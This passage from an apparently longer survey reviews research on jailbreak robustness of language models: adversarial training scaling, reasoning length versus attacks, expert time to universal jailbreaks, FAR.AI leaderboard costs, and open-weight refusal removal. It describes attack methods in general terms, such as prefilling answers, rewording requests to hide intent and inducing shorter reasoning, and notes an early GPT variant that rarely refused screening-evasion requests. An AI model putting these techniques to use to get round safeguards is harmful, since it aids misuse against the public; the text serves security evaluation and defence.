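They tested that explanation on the classifiers with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and retrained the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation in total, because they use more of it on each example.

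Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed. After training against attack strings at the end of a text, they resisted strings placed 90% of the way through, while the smaller models improved slowly or not at all. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of attack and defence. They calculated how much computing an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the developer spends more on adversarial training. For each model size, the relationship is roughly

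attack computing = k · (training computing)^s

where s is the slope of the line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The slope was below 1 at every size. If s were 0.5, a developer who doubled the training would make the attack only 1.4 times as expensive. An attacker whose budget grows as fast as the developer's therefore succeeds more and more often.

But k was higher for larger models. If k keeps rising with model size, attacking a large enough model will take more computing than defending it. This extrapolates from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about when, or whether, a leading chatbot would reach that point.

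The comparison also ignores that the developer trains the model once, whereas these attacks search for a new string for each text. In spam detection, a search using a millionth of the model's pre-training computing succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used as much computing as ten such searches cut the success rate to below 10%. A universal jailbreak removes the developer's advantage, since the attacker then also has to search only once.

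*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and likewise found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. It also found that some later stages of training made models less safe. One such stage trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and these pairs may include few attacks. Another rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct, which can make careful refusals less common. A developer can therefore weaken a model's refusals while improving its other abilities. In Anthropic's many-shot experiments, larger models learned faster from harmful examples.

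### More reasoning per answer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, instead of adding parameters. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn them of an attack.

Many of the tasks had a single right answer. In one set, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker filled this passage with examples meant to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, as in Anthropic's many-shot tests, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer.

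In some cases, a little extra reasoning initially helped the attacker. To give seven times the right answer, the model has to solve the problem and then multiply, which it couldn't do with very little reasoning. It began to ignore the examples only with still more reasoning.

Longer reasoning also helped when the model read a web page containing hidden instructions, reducing the attack success rate to zero in most settings. It helped against a collection of 35 published jailbreaks too.

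Human testers also found the models harder to break, though the difference was smaller. Forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
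|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the number differed little between the second, third and fourth levels.

A second language model, given up to 25 attempts to reword each harmful request, soon succeeded against o1 however long o1 reasoned. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which turned the request into a general question on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a question may not break o1's rules, and that the automatic judge was stricter than those rules. If so, the problem lies with the rules or the judge rather than with the reasoning.

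This fits their account of what a model needs to behave safely. It must tell instructions apart from other text, and there must be clear rules that it knows and applies to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules, so a model that reasons carefully about a vague rule can still reach the wrong answer.

An attacker may also try to make the model reason less. One prompt written to do this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A provider can watch for this attack because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to detect.

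Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust when attackers can't read it, but consistently less robust when they can. A likely reason is that each step is another chance for the model to write something harmful. If the chance were 0.1% per step and the steps were independent, an attacker would have a 10% chance of seeing harmful text after 100 steps and a 63% chance after 1,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract it or exploit the software tools the model uses while it reasons.

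*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. On this view, longer reasoning makes safety training more effective but can't replace it.

### More work on safeguards

The clearest sign of progress is the time experts need to break a model. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the older system. Testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the newer one, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

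The Institute has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Seven hours of work is not a serious obstacle for a well-funded group, but it is for someone with no experience, who would probably need far longer. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can use it until the provider notices and blocks it.

Expert time is also an imprecise measure. Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, calls it "pretty rough" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The time depends on who is testing and what they already know, and the Institute's testers have developed more sophisticated methods as defences improved. A model that took the team seven hours in 2025 might take them less time now. The comparison also involves only two systems, which the Institute does not name.

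Differences within a single model are more informative because its size and general ability stay the same. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The extra time must come from something specific to biology, such as a classifier trained on that subject. Providers also differ. Some recent models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others take about five hours.

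### How well capability predicts robustness

More capable models were only weakly more or less resistant to attack in a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. The Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on the science test GPQA and found an R² of 0.097. If more capable models understood harmful requests better and refused them more reliably, the relationship should be stronger, with the most capable models the hardest to jailbreak.

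R² measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line:

R² = 1 − (variation left after the line's predictions) / (total variation)

R² is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average of all the points. A value of 0.097 means that differences in GPQA scores account for 9.7% of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, and Davies confirms that the trend was slightly positive. The line is almost useless for predicting robustness. If the models' attack success rates typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, they would differ from the line's predictions by about 9.5 points.

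The figure shows that a model's test scores can't be used to judge whether it is well protected, but it doesn't show that capability has no effect. The companies behind the models put very different amounts of work into safeguards, which could hide an effect that would appear if one company enlarged a model and changed nothing else. GPQA measures only one kind of ability. Robustness was averaged over many kinds of harmful request, so the average could hide a large improvement on biology requests. The data also stop in 2025.

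### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares leading models under the same attacks. The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

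Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so an attack had to work on half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on half of another 24, before it was tried on all 72. Timm and colleagues called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. An answer counted as a success only if three automatic checks found that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details.

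| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These totals include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones.

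The costs of $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who drops weak attacks early and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Depending on the domain, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts both models under $300, but Gemini's cost is that low only when total spending is divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

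The figure for the other two models is a statistical limit. If n random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that the share of attacks that would work is below

−ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 attacks, the limit is 0.3%. From this limit, Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to spend at least about $14,200 on a search like theirs. This amount is the same for every model and domain in which they found nothing, so it reflects how long they searched and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected.

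### Where the differences come from

Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system blocked them before the model generated anything. The next table shows these block rates, averaged over the two halves of the test set, alongside the costs for the attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
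|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% blocked, $102 | 1%, $307 | 100%, none found | 1%, none found |
| Biological | 82%, none found | 99%, none found | 100%, none found | 90%, none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, $136 | 0%, $393 | 100%, none found | 11%, none found |
| Explosives | 0%, $164 | 0%, $316 | 100%, none found | 8%, none found |
| Cyber | 0%, $206 | 0%, $581 | 100%, none found | 88%, none found |

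The random search found no universal jailbreak wherever the system blocked more than 80% of the plain requests, even for Gemini and Grok, which were easy to break elsewhere. This supports the view that input filters matter. But GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the search in chemistry and explosives, where its system blocked very little in advance, so the protection there must have come from the model's own refusals or from later checks.

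The results for two versions of Grok also support this. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A general improvement in the model would probably have helped in all five domains. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the Claude and GPT models to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack.

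The biology result may make the defences look stronger than they are. In a sample of answers that people had checked, the automatic judges missed a third of the real successes in that domain. If they missed the same share in the main test, even a jailbreak that worked every time would have scored only 67%, short of the 75% it needed. The judges can't always have missed that many, since 10 biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed. The sample contained no successful attack on a Claude or GPT model, so nobody knows how many successes the judges would miss on those models.

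Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Anthropic found in its tests that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, though Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve. The costs also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

The most important limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*), FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately easier than it could have been, because it left out attacks in which the attacker changes the prompt after a refusal and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that attackers who adapt to a defence generally do better than fixed tests suggest. This helps explain how two models withstood all 1,500 attacks even though the UK AI Security Institute had broken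 every system it tested.

### Newer models

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but does not appear to have published a second round. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against models released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
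| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but attackers can try repeatedly. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success on chemical weapons would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and one success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, so these numbers can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

Differences between developers remain large. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in the second half of November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant.

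A newer model can also start out with weaker refusals than its predecessor. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that OpenAI supplied with its biological classifiers switched off. This variant rarely refused requests about evading screening, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a variant that refused every request. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the early variant failed to refuse.

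### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without a length cap, an input filter or an output classifier. Whoever runs it also controls decoding, so they can write the opening words of the model's answer, which is often enough to get past refusal training.

An open model's refusal training is part of its weights, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so known weaknesses remain in them. The developer also can't close an attacker's account or compare requests across accounts, because the requests never reach its servers. A company that hosts an open model can add filters for its own customers, but an attacker can use a different copy.

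FAR.AI's own methods show how easy this has become. It used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, to write many of the harmful requests and the sample answers for its test. It also used open models to rate the requests, because closed ones often refused.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is the protection that remains most effective after the model is published. The Institute mentions early evidence that developers can remove certain harmful material from the training data without damaging useful abilities. It is not yet clear how precisely they can do this, especially when the same knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses.

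Unprotected open models limit what filters on closed models can achieve, because an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. The filters still matter while closed models can do things that open ones can't. The Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones at the end of 2025. It suggests that governments and companies use such periods to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available.
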